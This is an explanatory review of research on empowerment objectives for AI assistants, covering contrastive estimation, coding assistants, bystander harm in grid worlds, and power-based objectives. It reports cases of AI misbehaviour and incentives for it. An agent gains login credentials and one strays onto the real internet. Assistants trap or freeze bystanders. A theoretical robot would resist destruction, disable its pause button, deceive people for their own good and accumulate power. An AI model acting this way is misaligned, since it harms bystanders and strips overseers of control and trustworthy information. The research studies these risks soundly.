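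### Learning what a person's actions change

Random commands show where a craft could go but not how this particular player would steer it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead estimate effective empowerment, the influence that a person's actual behaviour has on later states. They use contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones.

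1. The program records what the person and the assistant do, and pairs each moment with a state from later in the same episode.
2. One network learns to pick out the real later state from states that belong to other episodes. It sees the current state and both agents' actions.
3. Another network does the same without seeing the person's action.
4. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two networks' scores for the real later state.

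Apart from a constant, this difference estimates

log2 [P(later state | state, both actions) / P(later state | state, assistant's action)]

Suppose someone turns left or right equally often and ends up in the room on that side. Without seeing which way they turned, the best estimate of the probability that they are in the correct room is 1/2. Seeing the turn raises it to 1, so the reward is log2(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If boxes block both doors, the person stays in the hall whichever way they turn, and the reward is zero. The assistant therefore has a reason to move the boxes.

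Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this measure and how well the person does. If E is the person's effective empowerment and J is their average reward across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

√E ≤ (β/e) J

where e is about 2.72 and β measures how strongly the person favours better actions. This puts a floor under J. With β = 10, an E of 1 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and an E of 4 guarantees at least 0.54. (E is in nats here, which are like bits but use natural logarithms.)

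The proof assumes that every pattern of rewards across the states is equally likely, that every state is reachable, that the person is more likely to choose better actions, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. The first assumption, about the person's goals, matters most. Someone who wants one particular apple isn't equally likely to want everything else, and a guarantee about their average success across all possible goals doesn't ensure that they'll get the apple. For other distributions of goals, the objective needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want, which requires learning something about their goals.

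The experiments used only simulated people. On the grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' variance method, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the variance method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

Myers and colleagues also tested the new method in Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen, with a program trained by imitation in place of the person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new method, 39 with an assistant that inferred the cook's reward, and 5 with the variance method. An assistant that acted at random scored 69, so the new method's lead over the other two is less impressive than it sounds. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the pair scored 8.4 with the new method and 6.0 with random assistance.

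In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot, then add one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Filling that one might have produced a dish sooner, but following the cook gave the cook's choice of pot more effect on the outcome, which the assistant's reward encourages.

### Coding assistants that stop at a decision

Programmers often work with an assistant that suggests the next piece of code. If it suggests a long block with one wrong assumption, they may accept the block and then have to find and fix the mistake. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a choice to make.

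To produce a training example, they cut an existing program at a random point and asked a language model how likely each following token was (a token is a word or part of a word). They kept the longest continuation for which

−log2 P(continuation) < η

and trained the assistant to write that much and no more. The threshold η sets how much uncertainty the assistant may write through.

Suppose the existing code ends partway through the first line of a loop, and the three tokens that finish the line have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. Their combined probability is 0.92, or 0.12 bits. The next line could begin in many ways, and the word the programmer used has a probability of 0.3. Adding it brings the total to 1.85 bits. The assistant learns to stop at the end of the first line when η = 0.32, and to go on until the whole continuation has a probability below 1 in 16 when η = 4.

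The rule is linked to empowerment because a token's entropy limits how much information it can carry about the rest of the program. If the next token is predictable, the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. But an unpredictable token doesn't always matter. A programmer might be equally likely to name a variable "total" or "result", and the program would work the same either way. The rule is therefore better at finding code that people don't need to write than at finding decisions they care about.

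Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 programming problems, with larger language models simulating the programmer. With Gemma 3 27B as the programmer and Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative way of training or limiting that assistant. The advantage was much smaller in some other pairings, such as Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer with Qwen3 8B as the assistant (21.8% compared with 19.8%). The simulated programmers also couldn't change code once they had accepted it, which favours an assistant that stops early rather than risk a wrong guess.

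Eighteen people then tried an assistant with η = 4 and an ordinary version of the same Llama model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then worked on it for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| Result | Trained to empower | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
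| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Average number of suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in relevance could easily be. People rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from each assistant, and they accepted slightly fewer in total from the one trained to empower them, about 17 compared with 21. Its main advantage seems to be that it interrupted them less. The trial didn't include an assistant that just made shorter suggestions, and people might have been equally happy with that. The simulations included one with a limit of ten tokens, and it solved fewer problems than the empowering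 assistant.

### What people prefer and what they can do afterwards

A person's preference after 15 minutes may be a poor guide to whether an assistant leaves them with more control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found, in a large set of real conversations with AI assistants, that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Training assistants to please users in the short term may therefore train them to weaken people's control in the long term.

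Ellis and colleagues' participants preferred the assistant that did less, so people in short trials don't always prefer the more disempowering option. But the other assistant interrupted them more often. They might have preferred an assistant that wrote everything correctly to either of these, even if they gradually lost the ability to program without it.

Short trials can show that one assistant helps people with a set task more than another. The lander trial did this well, because every player used both copilots and the difference in success was large. To find out whether people gain lasting options, researchers would have to follow them for months and sometimes test them without the assistant. They would also need to study other people whom the help might harm, since each trial measured results only for the person using the assistant.

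### When an assistant gains control itself

An assistant's own empowerment can also change as it works. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) adapted Myers and colleagues' contrastive method to measure the empowerment of agents that act through text, for example by browsing websites. Their program learns to treat different descriptions of the same situation as alike, so that rewording a page doesn't count as a change in the world. They did not use the method to train agents.

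In simple text games, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment in a grid game fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and performance fell too. They also tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on realistic websites. Empowerment correlated strongly with reward in three of the four kinds of site, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but not in the shopping tasks, where Song and colleagues suspect that reasoning about prices was the main difficulty.

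One model had high estimated empowerment but did badly on a simulated copy of Reddit because it often left for the real internet, where it could reach many pages unrelated to its task. In a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, smaller models had higher estimated empowerment because they made up invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages. An agent rewarded for this estimate could therefore earn reward by producing errors.

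In another test, the actions that raised empowerment most were more worrying. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and hid the username and password on one of its pages. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, found them and logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits of estimated empowerment. Invalid details scored slightly below zero, which is possible only because the method is approximate. Most of the difference came from the password, since a correct username is useless without it.

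The agent needed to log in for its task, and it had no reward for empowerment. But an agent rewarded for its own empowerment would have a reason to look for passwords even if its task did not require them. Song and colleagues suggest using the empowerment measure to detect such behaviour, because it can flag a gain in access without a list of every forbidden action.

### Cannell's case for empowering others

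In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI safety and neuroscience, argues that having AI increase people's empowerment would nearly solve the problem of making it serve them. He reasons that control helps with almost any long-term goal, so an AI could serve people without a detailed model of what they value. It could give them more knowledge, health, wealth and influence, and let them decide how to use them.

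He thinks a capable AI will have to model itself and other people anyway to predict the future, and could use the same method to estimate how much control it or they will have later. On this view, a selfish AI and an altruistic one need much the same technology, and the main difference is whose empowerment they maximise. Shah and colleagues' pendulums are a small example. When the researchers changed the stronger pendulum's objective to its neighbour's empowerment, it began to lift the neighbour.

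Cannell considers an AI that maximises only its own empowerment the clearest example of a dangerous AI, because it would be indifferent to people. Critics of curious or power-seeking AI agree with him about the danger, but they disagree with him about whether a designer can make an agent safe by having it maximise other people's empowerment instead.

### Options people want to give up

The hovering copilot is a problem for this view, as are Franzmeyer and colleagues' short-sighted helpers, which kept another agent away from an apple at the end of a tunnel. Someone may want to be at a landing site or in a dead end even though both offer few options. In a more ordinary example from Myers and colleagues, having a child gives a couple fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from becoming parents.

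A commenter on Cannell's essay gave the examples of tourists who board a submarine and protesters who tie themselves to a tree. These people want to commit to something and accept the consequences. The commenter cited the hovering copilot as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise.

Cannell replied that the game is too short. A real lander has limited fuel and crashes if it hovers for too long, and a pilot who lands safely may have years of choices ahead. This is a good answer for the lander, and it also fits the tunnel, where helpers that looked further ahead let the other agent through.

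But a longer horizon makes another problem worse, because an assistant that looks far ahead may never favor spending money that a person could keep for later. The reader argued that any cutoff has awkward cases, since short ones lead to hovering and long ones to hoarding. However far ahead the assistant looks, resting for an afternoon or eating an expensive meal alone may never give the person as much control later as it takes away now.

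Cannell accepts this, which is why his title says "almost". He suggests that an AI could learn what people enjoy in the short term and use empowerment for the long term. I think this concedes more than he admits. An assistant that balances enjoyment against later options needs to know what someone enjoys and how much it matters to them, so it still has to guess what they want.

He would also accept outcomes that others would consider failures. He says an AI that empowers a narrow group of people might try to end reproduction, though he thinks this is less likely if the AI empowers humanity as a whole.

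### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered Cannell in the comments and then in a longer post, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. In the comments, he separated three questions: whether an AI would have a reliable concept of empowerment, whether training would make it want to empower people, and whether the result would be good.

Byrnes argues that an AI that learned the concept of empowerment from everyday examples of people helping each other might not know how to apply it in a very different future. Similarly, he understands the word but has no idea how he would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He suggests that researchers work out a formula for empowerment now and teach it to the AI directly. Cannell replies that he already has a built-in objective in mind, not a concept learned from examples.

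Byrnes's doubts about training come from how people respond to someone helpless. The sight may be unpleasant, and people can relieve that feeling by helping, by not thinking about the person, or by no longer seeing them as someone who matters. He wants to see the exact training signal that would reliably produce helping. Cannell says his essay doesn't claim to provide one, and that a selfish AI would also have to locate itself in its own model of the world. But an AI that failed to recognise people could harm them, whereas failing to locate itself would only make it bad at being selfish.

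Byrnes's strongest objection is that people value some things for their own sake, such as having fun and avoiding suffering, whether or not these give them more control. Cannell thinks the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change anyway. Byrnes replies that these values determine whether the future is worth having, so it matters a great deal how they change.

Byrnes gives the example of an AI that could spend Monday gathering resources and hand them to someone on Tuesday, or spend Monday brainwashing that person to be hungrier for power. Either way, the person has more control from Tuesday on, and Byrnes doesn't see how the formula would rank the gift higher. Cannell answers that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. That makes brainwashing inefficient but doesn't rule it out, and the AI could do both. Cannell also writes that such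 an AI would eventually try to change some aspects of people's minds, though he expects the changes to be in their long-term interest.

A better measure might meet some of these objections. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the standard formula for ignoring the limits of human reasoning, whether people attain their goals, and how to combine the power of several people. Its alternative models how people behave, including what they know about the AI's actions and what they expect of others based on social norms, so an option that someone would never discover or manage to use needn't count as power. It still measures what people could achieve, so it doesn't by itself determine when an assistant should let them give up power for something they enjoy.

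Even if designers found the right measure, they would have trouble checking that an AI was pursuing it. Cannell expects an altruistic AI to begin by increasing its own knowledge and resources, because these would help it empower people later. A selfish AI would do the same, and might help people for as long as doing so served its own goals. He concludes that people may not be able to tell the two AIs apart by what the AIs say or do, and suggests examining their internal workings and testing them in closed simulations.

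## What happens to bystanders and groups

Even if designers could confirm that an assistant was increasing its user's empowerment, they would still need to know how it affected other people. For example, a robot that helps a nurse also works around patients, visitors and other staff. The trials of assistants for a single person did not measure the effects on bystanders like these.

### A box in the hallway

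Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, built a set of small grid worlds called Disempower-Grid to study what happens to bystanders. Each contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. In the basic version, the user and the bystander each earn a reward by touching a key and then reaching a star. Both can stand on the star at once, so they aren't competing. The user starts in a corner with boxes in the way. Only the assistant can move the boxes, and it doesn't know anyone's goal.

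The simulated people learned first, alongside an assistant that acted at random. The researchers then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment, which they estimated by sampling random moves for the user. They also trained assistants on Du and colleagues' variance measure and Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures of discrete and entropic choice.

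The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box into a narrow hallway, which shut the bystander in. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved aside. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, and it would have earned no extra reward for doing so.

The bystander lost control under all four objectives, and in three other hand-made grids. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less, yet harmed the bystander about as much. In another grid, an assistant without a body could move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps. It froze the bystander more often as training went on, although it was rewarded only for the user's empowerment. This fits the earlier argument about unpredictable neighbours, except that here the assistant immobilised someone for the user's benefit rather than its own.

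Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goals. In 106 of them, the user's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell. The four exceptions all had a goal in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box. But every version had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the 106 cases show that the goals' locations hardly matter in this building and are little evidence of how often the problem would arise in others. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time.

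### When one person's gain is another's loss

Yang and colleagues leave it to future research to formalise the conditions under which an assistant disempowers others, but a simple example with one box shows how a bottleneck works.

Let E_U(x) and E_B(x) be the user's and the bystander's empowerment when the assistant leaves the box in place x, and let p(x) be the probability of that place under the reference policy. If x* is the place that gives the user the most empowerment, the assistant disempowers the bystander when

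E_B(x*) < Σ p(x) E_B(x)

Suppose the box can end up in the user's corner, in the hallway, or in an alcove off the user's room. The alcove is slightly worse for the user than the hallway, because a box in the alcove fills a cell the user could have entered.

| Where the box ends up | States the user can reach | States the bystander can reach | Total empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's corner | 2 (1 bit) | 8 (3 bits) | 4 bits |
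| Hallway | 9 (3.17 bits) | 2 (1 bit) | 4.17 bits |
| Alcove | 8 (3 bits) | 8 (3 bits) | 6 bits |

An assistant that counts only the user's empowerment chooses the hallway. Compared with a reference policy that picks each place equally often, this choice lowers the bystander's empowerment by 1.33 bits, from an average of 2.33, and raises the user's by 0.17 bits. The assistant would choose the alcove if its reward weighted the bystander's empowerment even a tenth as much as the user's.

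Without the alcove, the two people's interests conflict. Wherever the box goes, one of them is left with 1 bit, and no choice of weights can change that. Designers therefore need to know whether an assistant harms bystanders because it has no better option or because its reward ignores them.

The measured harm also depends on the reference policy. Yang and colleagues compare the assistant with one that acts at random, which will sometimes block a hallway by accident. An assistant that did nothing would leave the box in the user's corner, and compared with that, the bystander's loss would be 2 bits instead of 1.33. A random reference can therefore understate the harm that people would notice if they remembered the room before the robot arrived.

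The experiments' set-up also limits what they can show. Yang and colleagues started the user trapped in a corner to get the strongest contrast between the user's gain and the bystander's loss, though they say that harm can also occur when the user doesn't start out trapped. The bystander's behaviour is fixed before the assistant's training begins, so the bystander can't learn to avoid the assistant or ask it to move a box, as a person would. Adapting could reduce the harm, but could also hide it, since someone who stops using a hallway no longer bumps into a box there.

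### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is joint empowerment, which here adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried it in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and it largely worked, though they had expected it to fall short. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. An appendix reverses the split, reporting a rise in 51 layouts and a small, non-significant shortfall in 55, so "about half" is the safest reading.

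The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's was lower than with an assistant that served only the user. Yang and colleagues therefore doubt that joint empowerment is a good objective for an assistant whose main job is to help one person. Their doubt seems too strong. In the original grid, both people still did better with joint empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random, and a hospital might accept a slower robot to keep its corridors clear. Users also have their own reasons to care about bystanders. The paper quotes Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who works on assistive robots, as saying that patients won't regularly use a device unless it makes their caregiver's life much easier.

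Joint empowerment would be harder to use in a crowd, because the assistant has to know what each bystander is able to do. It would also be hard to tell whether it was working. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a check that needs only records of what people were trying to do and whether they managed it. If p is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and q is how often they would attain a goal by chance, the check computes

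p log2(p/q) + (1 − p) log2[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

With q = 0.25, a success rate (p) of 90% scores 1.37 bits and one of 40% scores 0.08. A bystander whose score fell this much after a robot arrived would be losing the ability to get things done. But the score has to be read alongside p, because it rises again if people do worse than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues developed it for one person working with one robot, and they intend it as a measurement, not a reward for training.

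### An objective that counts attainable goals

Adding up agents' empowerment in bits does little to protect the person with the least control. A large enough gain for one agent can outweigh another's loss of every option, as the door-locking game showed. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that limits such trade-offs and replaces empowerment with a measure of whether people could get what they might want.

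A robot with this objective goes through the following steps.

1. It starts with a list of goals that a person might have, such as being in a particular place. It doesn't try to guess which goal the person really has.
2. For each goal, it predicts what the person would do if they were pursuing it. The prediction allows for habits, mistakes, social norms and what the person believes others will do.
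3. It estimates the probability V(g) that the person would attain goal g, given how the robot itself is going to behave.
4. It combines these probabilities into the person's power, W = log2 Σ V(g)^ζ.
5. It combines everyone's power into a single score for the present, U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η.
6. It adds up the expected scores over time, counting later ones for less, and favours actions that lead to a higher total.

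Heitzig and Potham square each goal's probability of success (ζ = 2) so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has log2(4) = 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1, so that person has log2(1) = 0 bits.

The fifth step adds a concern for inequality. With ξ = 1, each person adds a penalty of 1 divided by the effective number of goals they can attain. Two people with two goals each have penalties of 1/2, which total 1. If the robot leaves one of them with only one goal, that person's penalty rises to 1, so the total gets worse however many goals the other person gains. Trade-offs are easier when people have more goals. The robot could take one goal from a person who has 20 if it gave two more to someone else with 20, or five more to someone with 40.

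If each reachable state counts as an attainable goal, the alcove in the box example has a total penalty of 0.25 and the hallway 0.61, so the robot would choose the alcove. Without an alcove, it would choose the hallway, whose penalty is only slightly lower than the 0.63 for the user's corner. Even a robot averse to inequality can't satisfy both people if no available option does.

The exponent η, which is slightly above 1, discourages the robot from leaving people with very little power now in return for more later. The robot also chooses with some randomness instead of always taking the action with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham hope the randomness will reduce the damage if their measure leaves out something important about power.

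### What the robot would have reason to do

Heitzig and Potham used small examples to work out what this objective would encourage a robot to do, and some of the results are attractive. The robot would label its buttons and keep its promises, because people can attain more goals when they know how it will respond. It would usually divide resources equally and follow norms such as driving on the right. It would also limit the number of choices it offers, since people make more mistakes with a long list. Under one set of assumptions about how accurately someone chooses, it would offer about six options, and the person would pick the right one about 60% of the time.

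The robot would also ask for confirmation before acting on an order that might be a mistake. Heitzig and Potham calculated that it would ask twice if a patient person pressed the wrong button 10% of the time. Their 2026 follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reduces this to once because the new formula also counts the delay in the round that succeeds. The robot has an incentive to ask under both formulas, but exact predictions depend on small modelling choices.

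However, the robot would usually prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It would often leave its pause button working, but only if it didn't expect people to press it much, so it would be most likely to disable the button when people most wanted to use it. In one example from the follow-up, where a person's power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot leaves the button on only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven.

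It might also deceive people for their own good. Suppose two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a three in four chance of reaching their goal. If only one cooperates, that person has a one in three chance and the other is certain to succeed. If both defect, each has a one in six chance. Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, so the robot can get both to cooperate by convincing each that the other will defect. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this reduces the total penalty from 10 to about 3.6. Heitzig and Potham say that the better outcome might justify the manipulation. As a remedy, they suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions.

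The robot could also gain power, even though it isn't rewarded for doing so. In another example, it opens a series of boxes of switches, and only a robot can read the labels on most of the switches. It gives the person the switches they can use and keeps the rest, because handing those over would only delay the next box. The person's power grows with each box, but the robot's grows faster.

### One person, one door

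Heitzig and Potham's work is mostly theoretical. Their only experiment used a small grid with one robot and one simulated person, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

This shows that a robot can learn several useful steps in a row from a reward based on attainable goals. But the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot would divide power between people, which is the part of the objective designed to protect bystanders. The obvious next test is to put this robot in Disempower-Grid. The 2026 follow-up sets out conditions that a measure of power should meet and proves that they lead to formulas of this kind. It leaves new experiments to a companion paper.

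### How much the weights protect

The follow-up also shows how little protection ξ = 1 provides once more than two people are involved. Suppose that everyone starts with 1 bit of power. The robot will never take one person's last bit in return for any gain to k others if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, this guarantee covers only one other person. If three people have two goals each, their penalties add up to 1.5. Leaving one person with a single goal and giving the other two five goals each reduces the total to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the robot would take away one person's only choice to give the others a few more options. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham listed "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the likely results of their objective, but the objective at most prevents a fall in the total score.

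A larger ξ gives stronger protection. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others takes a ξ of about 20. But if the least powerful person has 3 bits of power and others have 4, then with ξ = 20, reducing that person's power to 2.9 bits would count as worse than denying unlimited power to three million of the others. A robot with this setting would spend nearly all its effort on whoever was worst off, even when it could do almost nothing for them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights.

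The list of goals implicitly gives some options more weight than others. For example, one person might be able to reach ten beaches but no hospital, while another can reach a hospital and one beach. If each beach is a separate goal, the first person has 3.32 bits of power and the second has 1. If "go to a beach" is a single goal, the first has 0 bits and the second still has 1. Whoever writes the list can therefore change who counts as disempowered, and a robot that could influence the list might do the same. The follow-up suggests making every possible state of the world a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. But someone still has to decide how finely the robot's model divides the world into states, including whether the ten beaches count as one state or ten.

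The objective also gives little weight to what people can achieve only as a group. When the robot works out whether one person could attain a goal, it assumes that everyone else's goals are drawn at random. A strike or mass protest needs thousands of people to want the same thing at once, so the robot treats it as almost unattainable for each of them. A robot that made such action impossible would hardly lower anyone's measured power. Heitzig and Potham mention in the follow-up that designers could instead measure the power of every group, but they don't develop the idea. The robot would need a list of goals for each group, and even ten people can form 1,013 groups of two or more.
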